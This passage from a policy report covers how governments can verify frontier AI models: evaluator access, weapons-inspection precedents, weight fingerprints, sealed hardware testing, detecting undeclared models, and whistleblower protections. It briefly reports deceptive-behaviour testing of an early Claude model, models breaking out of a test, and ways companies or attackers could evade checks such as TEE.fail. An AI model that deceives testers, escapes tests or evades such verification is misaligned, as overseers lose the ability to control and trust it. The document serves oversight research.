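The experience of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, shows how access and independence can conflict. In April 2025, METR warned that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple software around the model. For GPT-5 a few months later, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its development. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, which METR said was not the case for its other published reports. METR had even better access to Anthropic in 2026, but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

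Companies let evaluators see more when the companies can control what becomes public. A government could let them control the published version if it had a legal right to the complete one.

METR said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepted free model access and computing credits. Not being paid removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs companies to invite it back.

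An outside evaluator can influence a company even without legal powers. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it internally or externally. Anthropic trained the model further before release and published the advice, though no law required it to do either.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further than the accord by asking signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. If evaluators remain scarce, companies may use the second exception often.

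### How chemical weapons inspectors protect secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors enter factories and military sites that contain valuable secrets. Under a procedure called managed access, the inspected party may hide things unrelated to the question the inspectors came to answer. The rules are most detailed for challenge inspections, in which one member country accuses another of breaking the treaty.

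1. The accusing country names the site and the suspected violation. The treaty organisation's executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so. The accused country can't refuse.
2. The accused country learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border. Once they arrive, it has to start recording vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors can check those records and search vehicles.
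3. The two sides negotiate the boundary of the area to inspect. The inspectors must get inside it within 108 hours of arriving in the country, and may then stay for up to 84 hours.
4. The site's staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can ask the inspectors to test samples only for chemicals relevant to the treaty. They can also ask them to enter only some of the buildings, but the inspectors choose which ones.
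5. If the country withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. For example, it might let them look under the edge of a cover to confirm that the object is too small to be a chemical reactor.

Inspectors can limit what they learn from a chemical sample by using an instrument in "blinded" mode. The software compares the sample with a library of chemicals that the treaty covers and reports only the matches, so a company's secret ingredient does not appear on the screen.

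Inspecting a random selection of buildings keeps most of a site private but can miss a violation. If three of 20 buildings contain evidence and the inspectors enter five, they have a 60% chance of entering at least one of the three. If only one building contains evidence, the chance is 25%.

Inspectors have used gentler versions of these rules in thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, and the chemical industry has continued to support the treaty. But no country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how managed access would work against a government determined to cheat. The timetable would also be much too slow for AI, because staff can delete a model in minutes, whereas chemical residue can remain after workers have removed the drums. The rules would therefore have to require AI companies to preserve their models and records even before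 inspectors announced a visit.

### The failure of the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, which helped the Soviet Union hide its programme inside Biopreparat. In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. By March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional random visits and face an investigation if another member accused them of a violation.

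The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, saying it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". American drug companies had opposed random visits for years. Much of a biological product's value can lie in the strain of microbe that makes it and the conditions in the fermenter, which a visitor might learn about from a swab or a glance at a control panel.

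Mahley's other main objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats. Staff could clean a fermenter before visitors arrived and say it had only ever made vaccines, so a visit that found nothing would prove little. The United States also had secret biological defence research to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that this research included building a small germ factory from commercially available parts. American officials also worried that countries such as Iran would use the protocol to attack Western controls on exports of biological equipment.

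Fear for company secrets was therefore only part of the reason, and may not have been decisive. European countries with large drug industries were willing to accept the protocol. British officials had held a practice inspection at a pharmaceutical plant and thought managed access could protect commercial secrets. But the other members would not go ahead without the United States, and the negotiations ended.

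To reassure companies, the draft also gave the visited country the final say over what visitors could see during a random visit. This made the visits less intrusive but also less useful, which strengthened the argument that they were not worth the risk. An AI agreement could easily repeat this problem, but its inspectors may be able to avoid some of the conflict between secrecy and usefulness, because computers can prove certain facts about a file without revealing its contents.

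### Fingerprints for AI models

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a number with 256 binary digits. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to create another file with the same fingerprint or to reconstruct a model from its fingerprint.

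A company could calculate the fingerprint of its model's weights before a test and file it with the regulator. The testers would check that the model they were given matched it. Months later, an examiner could calculate the fingerprint of the model on the company's servers and compare it with the one on file. If the two matched, the company would be using the same weights that the testers had examined. The regulator would not need to hold a copy of the weights at any point.

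The method works only if the examiner can trust the computer that calculates the fingerprint. Otherwise the company could present the tested file for inspection and run a different one for its staff. The fingerprint also has to cover the model's instructions, safeguards and tools, because changing these can change what the model does. Even a trivial update produces a new fingerprint, and comparing the two doesn't show whether the update matters. A company that adjusts its internal model every week would have to file a new fingerprint each time and explain what had changed.

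Outsiders can make a rougher check of which model a service is running by examining its answers. In 2024 the computer scientists Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared the answers of Meta's published Llama models with those from 31 commercial services that claimed to offer the same models. In 11 cases the answers differed by more than chance could explain. A company might have compressed the model to save money or altered it otherwise. The check needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. A regulator wouldn't have one for an internal model unless the company or a third party had kept it.

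Cryptographers can also prove that a particular answer came from a model with a particular fingerprint, without revealing the weights. These zero-knowledge proofs are still slow to produce. The 2024 zkLLM paper reports that a proof took up to 15 minutes for a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. A long hacking test involves thousands of runs of a much larger model, so an examiner could ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen answers, but not for a whole test.

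### Testing when both sides have secrets

A government may want to test a model without showing the company its test questions, while the company wants to keep the model's weights secret from the government. Secure hardware can allow both, because some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

The company and the government first agree on the testing program and inspect its code. The processor loads the program, calculates its fingerprint and signs that fingerprint with a secret key stored in the chip. After both sides check the signature, the company sends in its encrypted model and the government sends in its encrypted questions. The program runs the test, releases the agreed results and erases everything else.

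The agreed results can be too small to hide a copy of the model. Ten scores between 0 and 32, as in AISI's simulated network, contain about 50 bits of information, while a model with a trillion parameters might take up 8 trillion bits. Testers need full transcripts to spot cheating and broken tools, but these could reveal the company's methods. The two sides could compromise by letting the testers read a random selection of transcripts in a secure room.

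OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this approach with Anthropic and Britain's AISI. In the pilot, GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for a secret model, and a public set of biology questions stood in for a secret test. The pilot showed that the steps work together. A frontier model is far larger and needs many connected processors, which the sealed system would have to protect. For a hacking test, the system would also have to protect a simulated network for the agent to attack.

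The hardware has weaknesses too. In 2025 academic researchers used a device costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from secure processors made by Intel and AMD, in an attack called TEE.fail. The attacker has to open the computer and connect the device, which a company could easily do to a machine in its own data centre. The machine would therefore have to be kept in a guarded location, with seals or cameras that both sides trust.

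A simpler option is for government testers to bring their questions to the company's site and use a computer disconnected from the internet. The company keeps the weights in its building, and the testers take away or destroy the storage that held their questions. The testers can try new tools and follow up odd results, which is difficult inside a sealed program. But the company controls the building, and testers who spend months there may begin to defer to their hosts, as some bank examiners did.

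Nuclear arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem. Britain and Norway developed a device that checks a warhead's radiation but shows only a green or red light, because the detailed measurements would reveal the weapon's design. The country being inspected could rig such a device to show green, and the inspectors could rig it to record secrets. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. A government and an AI company could do the same with the computers they use for testing.

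### Finding a model the company has not declared

A fingerprint or a sealed test can establish much about the model a company presents, but not whether the company has a stronger one. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a partial solution in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally record fingerprints of the weights they were training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the company to show which declared training run each fingerprint came from.

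Inspectors could need only a small sample of chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for several months, about enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. If every chip keeps a complete record, inspectors who examine 59 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one used in the secret run. They would not need to see the weights unless the company failed to explain a fingerprint.

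This assumes that the inspectors know where all the chips are and that the company can't alter the records. It also requires features that ordinary AI chips don't have. For now, an examiner looking for an undeclared model has to rely on the company's own computing records and on staff who know whether those records are complete.

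## Employees and former employees as sources

The engineers who trained and tested an undeclared model are the people most likely to know about it. Insiders told Western governments what Biopreparat really did, and an insider at Ranbaxy told American drug inspectors which records to examine. Dozens or hundreds of people at a frontier AI company may know what its newest internal model can do, but many of them have promised in writing not to disclose it.

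### What keeps staff silent

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to promise never to criticise it. He refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The promise would have covered even criticism based on public facts, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by LawAI, a think tank on AI law. The agreement also forbade former staff to mention its existence, which helps explain why outsiders took so long to hear of it.

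In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a way to raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and the freedom to go public if companies did not provide one. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Lawyers for OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that the company's agreements made staff ask its permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up any reward for doing so.

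Equity gives a company influence over its staff even without such an agreement. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) puts the median pay of an Anthropic engineer, based on employees' own reports, at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it ($245,000 to $317,000) in equity. Employees earn the equity gradually and can sell it only at certain times, so a dismissed engineer could lose several years' worth. Anthropic's planned stock market listing should reduce the pressure on people who already own their shares, because they will be able to sell them.

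Many engineers also depend on their employer for the right to live in the United States. Someone on an H-1B work visa who loses a job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change visa or leave. Engineers who help with the government's classified tests could lose their security clearance, or face prosecution, for describing those tests to an official who isn't cleared. A company can also sue an employee for revealing a trade secret.

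Loyalty may also deter employees from reporting. Some researchers joined their company because they thought it was more careful than its rivals, and they may fear that a report to the government would delay their employer and help a competitor they trust less.

### Since 2024

OpenAI apologised when the exit agreements became public and promised to remove the offending terms. American employers can still ask staff to sign very broad confidentiality agreements. A court might refuse to enforce one against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees want to risk being sued.

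In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and other employees will notice that.

Some insiders now speak publicly despite the secrecy. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Later that month the *New York Times* reported that some OpenAI staff had warned executives that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, and that the executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy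 Roundup*). These warnings would have been more useful to an official than Coxon's accusation, because an inspector could have checked them, but they became public only after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test.

### An engineer with a lawful secret

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests an unreleased model and finds that it can take over a simulated bank network defended by people, which no released model can do. The company uses the model only to write its own code. It has broken no law and told no lies, but the engineer thinks the government should know what the model can do.

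| Rule | Who may receive the report | Does it protect a report of a lawful capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret immunity | American officials or a lawyer | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff | No |
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, some colleagues | Only from some staff, about a catastrophic risk |
| EU whistleblower directive | The employer, the authorities, sometimes the public | Only if it suggests a breach of the AI Act |
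| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, some colleagues | Only if the company has responded badly to the danger |

#### The trade-secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they reveal a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer. But they must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". If an engineer tells an official about a test result without suspecting a violation, the company could argue that the result was a trade secret and sue.

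The immunity also doesn't protect anyone from dismissal, and it doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials. An engineer who reported even a clear crime to Britain's AI Security Institute, which might be best able to test the model, could not rely on it.

#### The SEC's rule

Under SEC Rule 21F-17, no one may use a confidentiality agreement or any other means to stop a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17*, a review of cases settled since 2015, describes actions the SEC has taken against companies over terms in their separation agreements. In the first settled case, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC had no evidence that the company's agreement had silenced anyone.

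The rule would help the engineer only if the company had misled investors about the model. For example, the company might have written in a share offering that its models could not break into well-defended networks. If it had said nothing on the subject, the engineer would probably have no securities violation to report.

#### SB 53

California's SB 53 protects some reports about dangers that break no law. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents ("covered employees") when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who tests a model's hacking skills probably qualifies, but a colleague who trained the model and saw the same result might not. Courts may have to decide who counts, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Contractors don't qualify,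 although companies often hire them to test models.

The danger must also fit the law's narrow definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The law may not protect an engineer who worries that criminals could steal the model and direct it against banks, however large the likely losses.

The protection for reporting dangers might also not cover an Anthropic engineer, because it applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have done so. Anthropic has since said that most of its 2026 models fell below that level, which leaves open whether any exceeded it.

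Any employee, covered or not, can report a breach of SB 53. If the company left the engineer's result out of its summary to the state, or published a false statement about catastrophic risk, the engineer would have a much stronger case. Even then, the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified and weakened the safeguards.

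#### The EU directive

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, former staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation, and gives some protection against trade-secret claims. It also protects people who go public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

The report still has to concern an actual or likely breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that learned of an alarming capability and did nothing might well be in breach. An engineer could report that failure and describe the capability as part of the evidence. It is unsettled how far the Act covers models before they go on sale, so this route may not work for an unreleased model.

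An employee's legal options also depend on where they work. An engineer dismissed in California would struggle to use European employment law against the company, while a colleague in its Dublin office could go to an Irish tribunal.

#### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The Senate had not passed it by August 2026. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

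The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill, would protect reports of any breach of federal law connected with AI, and of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The engineer's finding could be such a danger. But if the company had restricted access to the model and tightened its security, it could argue that it had responded appropriately and that the engineer had nothing to report. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about the response, which have no precedent in federal whistleblower law.

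The bill creates two more problems for the engineer. It lists regulators, law enforcement agencies and members of Congress as recipients, but CAISI, which could test the claim, is not a regulator, so a report sent there might not be protected. The bill also protects only a "lawful act", and the existing trade-secret immunity doesn't make it lawful to reveal a trade secret about a legal capability. Congress could solve both problems by naming CAISI as a recipient and extending the immunity to any report that the new law protects.

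If the engineer qualified and the company retaliated, the remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. The company could not use a contract to take these rights away. However, the bill doesn't specify whether back pay includes unvested equity, and it does nothing for an engineer whose visa the company stops sponsoring.

#### Ways to close the gap

Some laws already protect employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. Illinois and New York protect those who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so an engineer might be better protected in a company's New York office than in its San Francisco one. Since 1999, Britain has protected workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety.

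A legislature could also require companies to tell the government when a model passes a specified level of capability. An engineer who reported that a company had failed to do so would then be reporting a breach of law, so ordinary whistleblower protections would apply. Officials would still need those protections to cover dangers that legislators had not anticipated.

### How often insiders inform authorities

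The best evidence comes from research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds, compared with about 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name became known, the employee said that they had been dismissed, had left under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

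Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to report fraud. In one study, employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere. The government pays for much of American health care, and the False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of the money it recovers. The study covered only frauds that were discovered, so it doesn't show what proportion of all frauds are reported by employees.

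Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used court rulings that made False Claims Act cases more or less attractive in different parts of the United States to test whether rewards also encourage weak or invented claims. Where the financial incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits and a larger share of them ended in a settlement, so the extra cases were not mostly worthless.

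Neither the False Claims Act nor the SEC's whistleblower program would reward an engineer for reporting a lawful AI capability. The Act pays a share of money recovered from fraud, and the SEC pays only for information about a securities violation that leads to successful enforcement (SEC, 2011). A lawful capability leads to no fine, so there is no money to share. A government that wants to hear about capabilities could instead pay informants' legal fees and compensate them for lost equity.

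There is much less evidence about AI companies. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic said they were worried about their employers' approach to AI. This suggests that many employees could become informants, but they may never contact an official.

People who work with AI developers can report possible breaches to the European Commission's AI Office through a secure online tool. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the tool but gives no figures for its use. Independent researchers, rather than an OpenAI employee, made the RubyGems incident public.

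### How far to believe an insider

An engineer may have seen a model's ten best results and none of its failures. Companies also divide secret projects between teams, so the people who train a model may know little about its tests. By the time a rumour from the workplace chat reaches an official, it can be mistaken for first-hand knowledge.

People who come forward are also unlikely to be typical of the staff. They tend to be more worried than their colleagues, and some have just lost their jobs. An angry former employee may still be right, and may be the only person willing to talk. Officials should ask sources how they know what they report, and record separately what the sources saw, what they heard from others and what they concluded.

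Officials can make serious mistakes when they rely on a source they can't question. Around 2000, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had built germ-weapon factories on trucks. The Germans didn't let American interrogators question him, but American analysts relied on him anyway, and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, repeated the claim to the UN Security Council in 2003. The factories did not exist, and Curveball later admitted making them up. Another source had seemed to confirm the story, but American military intelligence had already labelled that source a fabricator.

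A second employee's account helps only if it is independent of the first. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a company has a model with a certain dangerous skill. Suppose an employee would report the skill 80% of the time if it existed and 20% of the time if it did not. One report raises the chance to 31%, two independent reports to 64% and three to 88%. If the second and third employees are repeating what the first one told them, the chance stays at 31%.

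Documents can support an employee's claim better than a second witness can. Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker at the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to the federal laboratory regulator in 2015 about unreliable tests. Inspectors visited the laboratory and found serious deficiencies, and the regulator revoked its licence the next year. Cheung had told the inspectors where to look, and they found the proof in the laboratory's own records and equipment. An AI engineer could help in the same way by giving the date of a test, the model's internal name and where the company keeps the results.

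### Interviews that everyone attends

A government can also learn from staff without waiting for a whistleblower. Examiners could interview a random selection of employees at every frontier company each quarter and ask them all the same questions. What is the most capable model you have used? Has any test result surprised you? Do you know of a test that the company stopped or did not write down? Because the selection would be random, being interviewed would not suggest that an employee had something to report.

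Suppose that 20 of a company's 400 technical staff know about a model it has concealed. If examiners interview 30 people at random, they have about an 80% chance of reaching at least one of the 20. If half of those 20 would lie, the chance of reaching someone who knows and will tell the truth is still about 55%. Examiners can improve these odds by choosing more people from the teams that train and test models.

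Interviews with employees must be private. Before the 2003 Iraq war, UN weapons inspectors had the right to interview Iraqi scientists alone, but many of the scientists insisted on a witness or a tape recorder, probably because they feared what their government would think they had said. A company lawyer at an interview would make employees similarly guarded, so they should be free to bring their own lawyer instead. Examiners also have to avoid revealing their sources afterwards. If only three people know about a test and an official asks for its results the morning after an interview, the company will suspect those three. To protect the source, the official could instead ask for every test result from that quarter.

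The law should require employees to answer a public body's questions. Employees who have to speak are in a stronger position with their employer, and perhaps with their colleagues, than those who volunteer. A statutory duty would also override any contract that forbade them to speak. The EU's formal requests for information don't place this duty on employees, because they go to the company, whose lawyers can write the reply.

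Employees might worry that an honest answer would get them or their team into trouble. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 by letting pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish people for accidental violations that they report promptly. The reports can describe any hazard, even if nobody broke a rule, and an AI agency would want the same kind of information about capabilities that are lawful but dangerous.

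Some interviews with employees may soon take place without a law requiring them. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to the company's systems, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match the commitment. Evaluators who work inside a company can talk to its staff, but the company can limit whom they meet and what they later tell the government.

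Evaluators may also need protection from retaliation. If a researcher at an independent testing organisation discovered that a developer had designed a test to make its model look weak, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would clearly protect them from retaliation by the developer, because they don't work for it. A similar gap affected the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud. According to two senators who wrote its whistleblower section, the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company.

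### Companies' fears about leaks

Companies have good reasons to worry about wide protection for people who reveal their secrets. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire an engineer from a rival, obtain the rival's training methods and claim that the disclosure was whistleblowing. LawAI, which supports stronger protection, accepts this argument and adds that a public account of a dangerous capability could help criminals or a foreign government reproduce it. A foreign spy caught with a company's files might also claim to be a whistleblower.

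A law can deal with most of this by limiting where the information goes. It could protect reports to one secure government office and keep the ban on telling competitors or the public. It could also exclude the model's weights and source code from that protection. An official can learn that a model is able to break into a bank's computer systems without seeing either, and can then ask the company for access to the model. According to LawAI, Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy writer Dean Ball, both usually wary of AI regulation, have reacted favourably to whistleblower bills.

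Some companies may respond to whistleblower protections by sharing less. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* suggests that defence contractors could become more reluctant to show the government unfinished models if a broad reporting scheme came with such protections. American testing depends largely on companies' goodwill, so this would be a real loss. But these protections also give companies less reason to withhold a model, because officials may hear about it from staff.

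It is harder to decide what should happen if the secure office ignores a warning, or if the White House tells it to ignore one. Gitau and colleagues would protect a person who then went public, and also one who faced an imminent and serious danger. Companies could reasonably reply that an engineer with a partial view is badly placed to judge whether the government has acted, since officials may be unable to say what they have done. A compromise would let the engineer go next to an inspector general or a congressional committee whose members can read the secret evidence. The law could then protect a public warning only if they also failed to respond within a fixed time and the warning left out details that would help someone copy the capability.
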